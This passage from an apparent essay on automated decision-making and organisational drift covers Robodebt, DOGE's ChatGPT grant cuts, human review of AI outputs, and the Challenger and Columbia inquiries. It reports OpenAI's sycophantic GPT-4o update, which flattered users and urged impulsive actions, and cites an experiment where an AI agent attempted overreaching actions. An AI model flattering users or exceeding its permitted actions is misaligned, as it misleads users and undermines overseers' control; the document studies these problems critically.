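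The case involved deliberate deception as well as drift. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS general manager had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they prepared the submission. It made a similar finding about a senior DSS official who misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It considered the admissible evidence too weak for criminal charges against either official.

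In 2017, after newspapers had run many stories about wrong debts, a DSS lawyer advised that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or case. The Ombudsman nevertheless reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers used that report to answer their critics. In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but DSS did not have it finalised or act on it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging could not prove a debt without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

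The builder's influence explains only part of this. The Royal Commission also described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and Holmes wrote that culture "is set from the top down". DHS's control over the design mattered most in early 2015, when the proposal that went to Cabinet did not name averaging, the choice that made the scheme unlawful. From 2017, DSS knew what the software did and defended it, so by then averaging was the owner's decision as well as the builder's.

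### Prompts that acted as policy

In 2025 the wording of a prompt helped decide which American scholars lost their funding. The chairperson of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, awards grants after receiving recommendations from a council of private citizens. In early April, more than 1,400 grantees received notices ending grants worth over $100 million in total. The notices had the chairperson's signature on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

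Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, chose which grants to terminate. In the grantees' lawsuit, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the terminations with no statutory power to do so.

The administration wanted to end grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. A DOGE staff member put hundreds of grant descriptions through ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. He testified that he had not defined DEI for the system and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT's interpretation therefore became the working definition for a presidential policy.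 The words "at all" set a very low threshold, since the faintest connection was enough for a yes. That wording suits someone who thinks missing a DEI grant is far worse than cancelling an unrelated one. PBS reported that the projects labelled as DEI included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

The government argued that any discrimination by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". In a passage reproduced by SDNY Blog, she pointed out that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* includes a passage showing that the final spreadsheets drew on recommendations from NEH staff as well as ChatGPT's answers. The DOGE staff also had political backing that an ordinary data team lacks, and they took over the choice of grants openly.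 The case is therefore better evidence of how much a prompt's wording can settle than of how decisions drift.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a system prompt instructing an AI model to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, unless they directly supported patient care. ProPublica reported in 2025 that neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to judge that. Lavingia told its reporters that he only handed over a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that people reviewed every termination. Department staff said they could not see who made the final decisions. How far the prompt determined which contracts were cancelled depends on how closely the reviewers checked them.

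### The case for coded rules

Software can be more lawful and more consistent than the officials it replaces. Bovens and Zouridis take this objection seriously, and write that a system-level bureaucracy can look like "the zenith of legal rational authority". Unlike an official, a program isn't influenced by seeing who came by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where it covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Zouridis and colleagues concluded in 2020 that automation had made large agencies more equitable and efficient in many respects.

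Automation does not always make the remaining officials mechanical. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) studied 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. Automation made them apply rules more strictly, as expected, but it also unexpectedly made them take more account of other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors. The inspectors felt they had less discretion, but this did not explain the change in how they enforced the rules. The study measured their style of enforcement, not the quality of their decisions.

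The objection is a good argument against bringing back the sewing discount. A coded rule is also easier to challenge than an official's hunch, because somebody wrote it down and it applies to every case. A court could reject the designers' reading of the Dutch travel-expenses scheme, and the Australian government could refund people as a group once it accepted that averaging was wrong. But applying one rule to every case also spread the Robodebt error to hundreds of thousands of people, and a coded rule loses some of its advantage when nobody can extract it from the program, as in van Eck's cases.

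Consistent treatment can also be unfair to people in unusual situations. Dutch prosecutors could once lower the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that began in 1990, the law no longer allowed such reductions, and the collection agency had no way to make them. Bovens and Zouridis therefore proposed hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the software cannot take into account.

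The case for coded rules is strongest where a legislature has already written the rule as a set of conditions, as the Dutch parliament largely had for student grants by 1986. But no law or company policy sets the insurer's cut-off, so the software consistently applies a number that only the data team chose. A prompt with an undefined term may not even produce consistent results, because a language model can answer the same question differently for two similar grants.

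## How approval stops being a decision

One obvious safeguard against rules that nobody authorised is to have a person approve each result before it takes effect. Suppose the insurer's board orders this after the complaint about the flooded house. The model may now only recommend paying a claim or holding it back, and one of the claims director's staff must approve every recommendation. Every file then carries a signature on the owner's behalf.

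An approval is a decision only if the person approving examined the case in a way that could have led them to refuse. Otherwise it is *ratification*. The Dutch grants officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's result were ratifying it. At the insurer, a reviewer who reads the file and agrees with the model has decided the claim, while one who agrees because there is no time to do anything else has ratified it. The company's records look the same in both cases.

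### Forty-three seconds a claim

The insurer's 10,000 claims a week come to 2,000 each working day. Suppose the director assigns four reviewers, who each have six hours a day for this work. Together they have 24 hours a day, or about 43 seconds per claim.

Forty-three seconds may be enough to check a claim for a stolen bicycle with a receipt, but nobody can read a surveyor's report on a flooded house in that time. If a proper check takes ten minutes on average, the four reviewers can examine 144 claims a day, about 7% of the total. The company would need 56 reviewers to examine them all. The board wanted more human judgement, but its order leaves reviewers too little time to judge most claims. If the same four people worked only on the 300 claims a week that the model refers, they would have 24 minutes for each.

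Reviewers would probably ration their time, perhaps spending ten minutes on each of 100 doubtful claims a day and 14 seconds on each of the other 1,900. This works if they pick the right 100, but the quickest way to find doubtful claims is to use the model's own score. If the model makes a serious error in a customer's favour, or against a customer whose file looks ordinary, that claim is likely to be among the 1,900.

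*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that even motivated reviewers can handle only so much, and that using a second AI to check the work just moves the problem, because an accountable person must then verify the second AI's work. That argument is weaker if the second AI is reliable enough for people to check only a sample of its work, though someone first has to show that it is that reliable.

### What the reviewer sees

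In 43 seconds, a reviewer has time to read a screen but not a file, and the data team designs the screen. For the flooded house, it might show a score of 84, a recommendation to hold payment, and three accurate reasons: a new policy, a high value and no email address. The customer's photographs of the water are in an attachment that the reviewer would have to open separately. The team's choice of what to display largely determines which objections a reviewer can think of, even if the team isn't hiding anything.

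Better displays help less than one might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Participants who saw a log of the steps with summaries missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. If an owner had asked these reviewers whether the new display helped, they would probably have said yes.

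Experts take shortcuts too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations from the system do not consistently reduce deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

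### The price of disagreeing

At the insurer, agreeing with the model takes one click. To disagree, a reviewer has to write down the reasons, attach evidence and get a team leader's consent, which might take 12 minutes, as long as 17 approvals. A reviewer who objects to five of the day's 500 claims has 36 seconds left for each of the others, and looks slow to a manager who counts claims per hour.

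Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has described overrides that need a written justification and a supervisor's approval. He has also said that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its principles for real oversight that overriding must not damage a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput.

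A company that asks reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the model pushes them to agree with it. A reviewer who pays a claim against the model's advice and is wrong also has to explain the mistake alone, whereas one who followed the advice can point to the model's score. Companies still have a good reason to ask for justifications, since a reviewer may overrule the model out of prejudice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports evidence that bias against black defendants may explain some departures from a tool's advice.

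### Why accurate systems get less scrutiny

Reviewers who have seen a system get hundreds of cases right have less reason to look hard at the next one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment measured how much the radiologists deferred to the suggestions but could not show how much of their trust those first ten had created.

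In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested recruiters who assessed résumés with AI of differing quality. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and tended to follow its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right 75% of the time stayed more alert. Athey and colleagues' model predicts this loss of effort, but the better AI can still be the better choice, because a person who blindly follows a very good system may get more cases right than an alert person with a bad one.

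Paying for vigilance gets more expensive too. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the insurer pays a reviewer w for every claim that turns out to have been settled correctly. A proper check costs the reviewer effort worth c and always finds the truth, and the model is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who checks earns w − c. One who approves without looking earns w whenever the model happens to be right, or (1 − p)w on average. Checking is worthwhile only if

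w − c ≥ (1 − p)w, which means w ≥ c/p

If c is £1 and the model is wrong on 5% of claims, the company has to pay at least £20 a claim. If the model improves until it is wrong on only 1%, the minimum rises to £100, because a reviewer who approves every claim without checking would still be paid 99 times out of 100. The company could pay only for errors that reviewers catch, which would bring the average cost back to about £1 a claim, but someone else would have to confirm each error. The calculation leaves out professional pride and concern for customers, which keep many reviewers careful without any bonus.

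Checking less is often reasonable. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports similar habits in a discussion with 22 software practitioners and academics. One of them would accept things without fully understanding them if the possible damage was limited. But estimating the damage takes knowledge of the system, and the participants worried that people lose this knowledge when they accept AI's decisions without thinking them through. A reviewer at the insurer may also see a delayed £200 payment as minor when the customer needs it for the rent.

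### Experiments with professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent experiment on whether human reviewers correct a biased system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, they gave 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI advice on hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Whoever built the AI had largely decided whether applicants would face discrimination before any reviewer saw a case.

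*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which wrong AI advice impaired doctors' diagnostic reasoning despite their training. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from the model GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done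 better alone.

However, reviewers stopped most of the overreach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which people supervised an AI agent that sometimes tried to do more than it should. Those who approved actions case by case let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Among the first 94 participants, rules written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, although only 16 of those people had written rules. Replacing individual approvals with a policy therefore does not automatically improve protection.

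Judges seem less deferential than the radiologists. *Man and machine* reports a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure deference, since a judge may agree with the tool for independent reasons. It also reports other studies in which judges often overrode AI, including one in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Judges also hear about the case from people other than the tool's builder, and they aren't ranked by clicks per hour.

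Two further studies support this, with qualifications. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, so the doctors had probably not adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale, though they might still have missed errors in those assessments. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts graded 280 runs of AI systems doing social science research, without knowing which setup had produced each run. Research with human checkpoints was more reliable. The researchers counted a person stopping a flawed study as a success, which gives credit for the power to refuse but would also make a very cautious reviewer look better than they are.

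*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical work on human oversight consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. A doctor given 75 minutes for six written cases has far more time per case than a reviewer handling 500 claims a day, so the laboratory results above may understate how much people defer at work.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Public software projects provide large-scale field evidence because they keep a record of who reviewed what. A developer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which someone with authority over the project accepts or rejects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4%. Only AI agents had reviewed another 22.7%, and a person had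 visibly taken part in the remaining 15.9%.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem that people approve AI code without checking it. In projects that received pull requests from both humans and AI, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI's and 30.8% of the humans'. Review rates differed much more between projects than between human and AI authors. People did take part differently, though. Among reviewed pull requests, humans alone had reviewed 25.2% of those by people and 8.1% of those by AI. About a quarter of human comments on the AI's work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% of comments on people's work. Someone who gives such an instruction may never ask whether the project wants the change. Duma and colleagues caution that a maintainer can also read code carefully and leave no comment.

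When people do review AI code, they seem to work harder on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds make the capacity problem worse when the number of changes is also growing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many projects have responded with rules that allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and a person to take responsibility. Projects with such rules see more disclosure and longer review discussions.

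DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the process proposing an action should not also be its only approver and auditor. When only AI agents review a pull request, a second agent from the same supplier, with the same blind spots, may satisfy a rule that every change needs a review but add little independent judgement.

### Green's critique and the replies to it

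If reviewers often approve whatever the system recommends, a rule requiring human review may do harm as well as too little good. Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 such policies. He found that they ask people to do things that, on the evidence, people cannot reliably do. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, give everyone a false sense of security, and let the agency and its supplier avoid answering for the tool.

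One of his examples is the 2016 Loomis case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and forbade judges to treat it as the deciding factor. Green argues that these conditions made the score acceptable even though no one had established that judges could use it as instructed. The insurer's board has done something similar. When the ombudsman next asks about a delayed payment, the director can truthfully reply that a person approved it, and the cut-off may never come up.

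Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) instead specifies what oversight needs. It says overseers must have enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The claims reviewers have formal power and presumably good intentions, but with 43 seconds and a summary they have poor access to the facts. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, and contrasts it with a "merely procedural formality".

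Most of the review arrangements that Green criticises would also fail the tests in these replies, so the main disagreement is about timing. Langer (2026) argues that organisations can achieve effective oversight only by repeatedly measuring how often reviewers detect and override errors, then improving the design. That requires a system already in use, whereas Green wants evidence beforehand. Langer's approach suits an insurer that can start with a few hundred claims and pay customers back for mistakes, but Green's is safer where the first errors could put somebody in prison.

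### An update that passed its checks

Even careful reviewers decide only the questions they are asked. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

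OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. The company also ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experienced staff try the model in what it called "vibe checks", and offered the update to a small number of users. The Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, but the deployment process included no test for it.

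Most of the results were good, and users in the trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the version felt off, and that three employees described a Slack channel the team had created to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

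OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model" because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision, without naming anyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update and that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product, but they do not say who gave the final approval. In both accounts, the people running the release weighed the testers' doubts against the numbers, and the team responsible for the model's tone had no veto.

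Under OpenAI's rules, a failed safety evaluation could stop a launch. The written policy opposed sycophancy, but no check with the power to block a launch covered it, so the people shipping the product decided how much was acceptable. Anyone with doubts about flattery had to argue against favourable test results, with a release already prepared. OpenAI had also earlier added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The insurer could have the same gap if its approval process for new versions of the fraud model covered accuracy, security and data protection but not how long genuine customers wait.

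Afterwards, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving model behaviour for each launch, and to blocking a release over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the process. These changes give someone a recognised right to refuse a launch on grounds that previously counted only as opinion. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations will not catch everything, so there may again be no test for the next unwelcome trait. Stopping it may then depend on whether the person approving the launch acts on a tester's vague unease.

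## How everyday practice replaces the written allocation of authority

OpenAI wrote a right to refuse a launch into its release process, but people can stop following a written rule without anyone repealing it. The same could happen to the note that the data team lacked in March, even if the insurer's claims director finally signs it. The note would set limits of 250 and 400 referrals a week and require each change to the cut-off to be reported.

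Each report takes half a day because it needs figures from the finance department, and the team makes a small correction most weeks. In June, while the director is on holiday, the team moves the cut-off from 80 to 79 without sending a report, and nothing goes wrong. By autumn it reports once a month, and only the changes it considers important. A data scientist who joins in November learns this habit and never reads the note. When a storm pushes referrals to 450 for two weeks, nobody objects, so the team starts to see the upper limit as a guideline.

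Other departments still rely on the note. The complaints staff notice that genuine customers are waiting longer, but assume the director approved whatever caused it. The director hears nothing and assumes the cut-off has hardly moved. A deliberate, recorded delegation has become drift, and the note now does some harm, because without it the complaints staff might have asked about the delays.

Jens Rasmussen, Scott Snook and Diane Vaughan each explained how organisations come to depart from their own rules. They disagree about what drives the change, and about whether anyone has to break a rule for it to happen.

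### Pressure from cost and workload

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter. Instructions are usually written with one task in mind, but workers have several to finish at once. Civil servants can therefore strike by following the rules exactly. Even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are unusually strict, researchers repeatedly found that operators modified them in ways that seemed sensible given the workload and the time available.

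Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured work inside three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the staff cannot cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by saving effort. Both pushes lead towards the accident boundary, and safety campaigns push back less steadily. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the variations that save time or money tend to last.

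Budgets and tired staff make the first two boundaries obvious. The accident boundary is harder to see because hazardous work usually has several layers of protection, and each group's margin depends on what other groups are doing. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables had each made savings that looked reasonable from their own position. Together, those savings left so little margin that a single act could sink the ship.

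A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced this movement towards the boundary under various conditions. It shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift, but because it was built from his theory, it cannot show how strong they are in real companies.

### Groups that rely on each other's rules

Snook, a US Army officer, studied a case in which the departures were harmless until two groups met. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, under the control of a radar aircraft, shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

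The operation had written rules to prevent this. Fighter pilots were supposed to search the zone each day before any other aircraft entered it, and everyone inside was supposed to use the same radio frequency and identification code. But the helicopter crews flew officials to meetings at times that kept changing, and waiting for the fighters was inconvenient. The crews had got used to going in first, and they kept using the frequency and code meant for flights outside the zone. The radar crew had spoken to them that morning but did not warn the fighter pilots.

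According to an encyclopedia article, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the operation's staff did not regard the helicopter unit as part of the operation and had never tried to include its flights in the daily flying orders. An officer had telephoned a senior staff member about the flight the night before, but no procedure passed this information to the fighters. In 1993 the Secretary of the Air Force had written that briefings before each mission were sufficient preparation for peacekeeping flights, a judgement that Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, calls "fatally inaccurate".

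In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook called the process practical drift. Planners write rules for the worst case, when every group depends closely on the others. On most days the groups hardly affect one another, so the rules seem excessive and each group replaces them with something that suits its own work. On the rare day when the groups do depend on each other, each acts as if the others were still following the original rules. The F-15 pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the zone because the rules said they would be, though this had long been untrue in practice.

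Rasmussen's account explains why the helicopter crews took the shortcut, and Snook's explains why the shortcut killed people. If the fighter pilots had known the local habit, they could have allowed for it. Similarly, the missing reports at the insurer do most of their harm because the complaints staff believe the director is receiving them.

### How the standard itself moved at NASA

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Vaughan described people who mostly did follow the procedures. She examined how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick sealed the joints between segments, with a primary ring to hold back the hot gas and a secondary ring as a backup.

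The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the rings at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the official inquiry, traced what happened when it did:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | They did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |
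| February 1984 | Damage to primary rings in two joints | They accepted up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had blown past primary rings in both boosters | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring was damaged too | NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

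The ring in the last row was in a nozzle joint, a different kind from the joint between segments that failed on Challenger. But the damage was nearly twice the calculated maximum, which should have cast doubt on the calculations for the other joints. By December 1985 Thiokol was asking NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the inquiry asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch. The booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, later called that entry an error.

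Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA engineers found something the design did not allow for, examined it through the approved procedure, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. That conclusion became the starting point for the next review. An auditor comparing practice with the rules would have caught the helicopters in Iraq entering the zone too early, but at NASA would have found a review before every flight and a written reason for most decisions.

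Vaughan's account fits less well with the Presidential Commission's findings that NASA required managers to report launch constraints to a higher level, and that the two highest levels did not know about this one. People were breaking a reporting rule as well as stretching a standard, much as the insurer's data team did.

Each successful flight seemed to support the last decision. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, compared this to "a kind of Russian roulette". Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 0.96 to the 24th power, or about 38%. So 24 safe flights were compatible with a risk that nobody at NASA would have knowingly accepted.

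### The signature and the judgement

On paper, authority over a launch ran through four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their equipment was ready. Project managers at NASA's centres, including Mulloy and his superior Stanley Reinartz at the Marshall Space Flight Center, reviewed the certificates. Above them was the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and above him was Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. The Presidential Commission reconstructed what each of them knew on the night before the launch.

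The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. In a telephone conference, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the company's engineers' recommendation against launching below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against the contractor's objection.

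At that point Thiokol had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again, with sketches and photographs, until they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Kilminster read out reasons for launching, and when Hardy asked for them in writing, Kilminster signed a fax. Boisjoly said that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody had asked him to contribute to the final version.

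The fax then took the place of the engineers' agreement. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich late that night about bad weather for the booster recovery ships but did not tell him about the argument over the O-rings. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter higher. William Lucas, Marshall's director, had heard early in the evening that Thiokol had raised a concern. At about five in the morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told him that the concern had been resolved in favour of launching. He saw the document with Kilminster's signature and passed nothing on. Aldrich and Moore, who had the authority to stop the launch, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

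Mulloy defended his silence by saying that the issue had been resolved at his level, where it belonged, and that the launch would break no existing criterion. This is close to Vaughan's view that the managers were following their procedures. The inquiry concluded instead that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Hardy's remark had influenced him much. Whichever account is right, NASA had a signature from Thiokol, the builder, that did not represent what Thiokol's own experts thought.

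The discussion had also reversed the usual burden of proof, under which a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger, because nobody had flown at such temperatures. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position when they felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update but the figures from users were favourable. That case involved a single release, so it resembles the argument on the eve of the launch rather than the years of shifting practice around the O-rings.

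In the late 1970s, Marshall's own engineers called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", but Thiokol prevailed and the basic design stayed. In 1986, Thiokol's engineers objected to the joint and Marshall's managers defended it. Both times, the view that let the programme continue won. This fits Rasmussen's idea of steady pressure better than any rule about who knows most, including the economic models of authority, which suggest that the better-informed builder will prevail.

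### Columbia and the shrinking owner

The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven crew members. Insulating foam from its fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also examined how NASA had reorganised the shuttle programme in the 1990s, when its budget was under pressure.

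In March 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended "considerably less NASA oversight". NASA accepted the advice and in October 1996 signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a company Lockheed Martin and Rockwell had formed to run shuttle operations. The company took over inspecting and modifying the shuttles, assembling the boosters, planning missions, training astronauts and much of the work on flight software, as well as safety inspections that NASA employees had done.

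NASA still owned the shuttles, managed the overall safety process and decided whether to "commit to flight". Its day-to-day role shifted towards audits, surveillance and gaining "technical insight" into the contractor's work. The contract rewarded the contractor for cutting costs, but the contractor had to pass a series of safety tests before it could earn any performance fee.

The number of NASA employees on the shuttle programme also fell. At the Kennedy Space Center it dropped from 1,373 in 1993 to 615 in 2002, and at Marshall from 874 to 337. At headquarters it fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003. Contractors lost staff more slowly, so the number of contractor employees for each civil servant rose from seven in 1993 to about nine in 2002.

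At Kennedy, NASA had used two engineering teams, one from the contractor and one from the government, to check each other's work. José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton in August 1995 to warn that this system would disappear. He considered it the most important reason for the shuttle's success and thought NASA was removing it to save money. By 2001 the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, thought it unlikely that NASA would ever take back the responsibilities it had transferred.

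Most of this was delegation, since NASA negotiated the contract openly and Congress accepted it. But nobody delegated the judgement behind the decision to fly. NASA formally kept the right to decide, while losing many of the people who could have questioned the contractor's advice.

The contract and the accident are less closely linked than the sequence of events suggests. Marshall had successfully resisted handing over its own contracts, so United Space Alliance was never responsible for the fuel tank that shed the foam. During the flight, employees of United Space Alliance and Boeing analysed the likely damage, but NASA's managers declined to request pictures of the wing, according to the part of the board's account that Spaceflight Now reproduced. NASA, which formally held the authority, therefore used it badly at the critical moment. The foam loss was a case of normalised deviance, because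 foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures and the shuttle had returned each time.

The board's remedies included an independent technical authority to control technical standards, separate from the people running the schedule. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) found twelve parallels between the Columbia accident and the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes later raised related questions about who checks a manufacturer's work.

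### What inquiries miss by studying accidents

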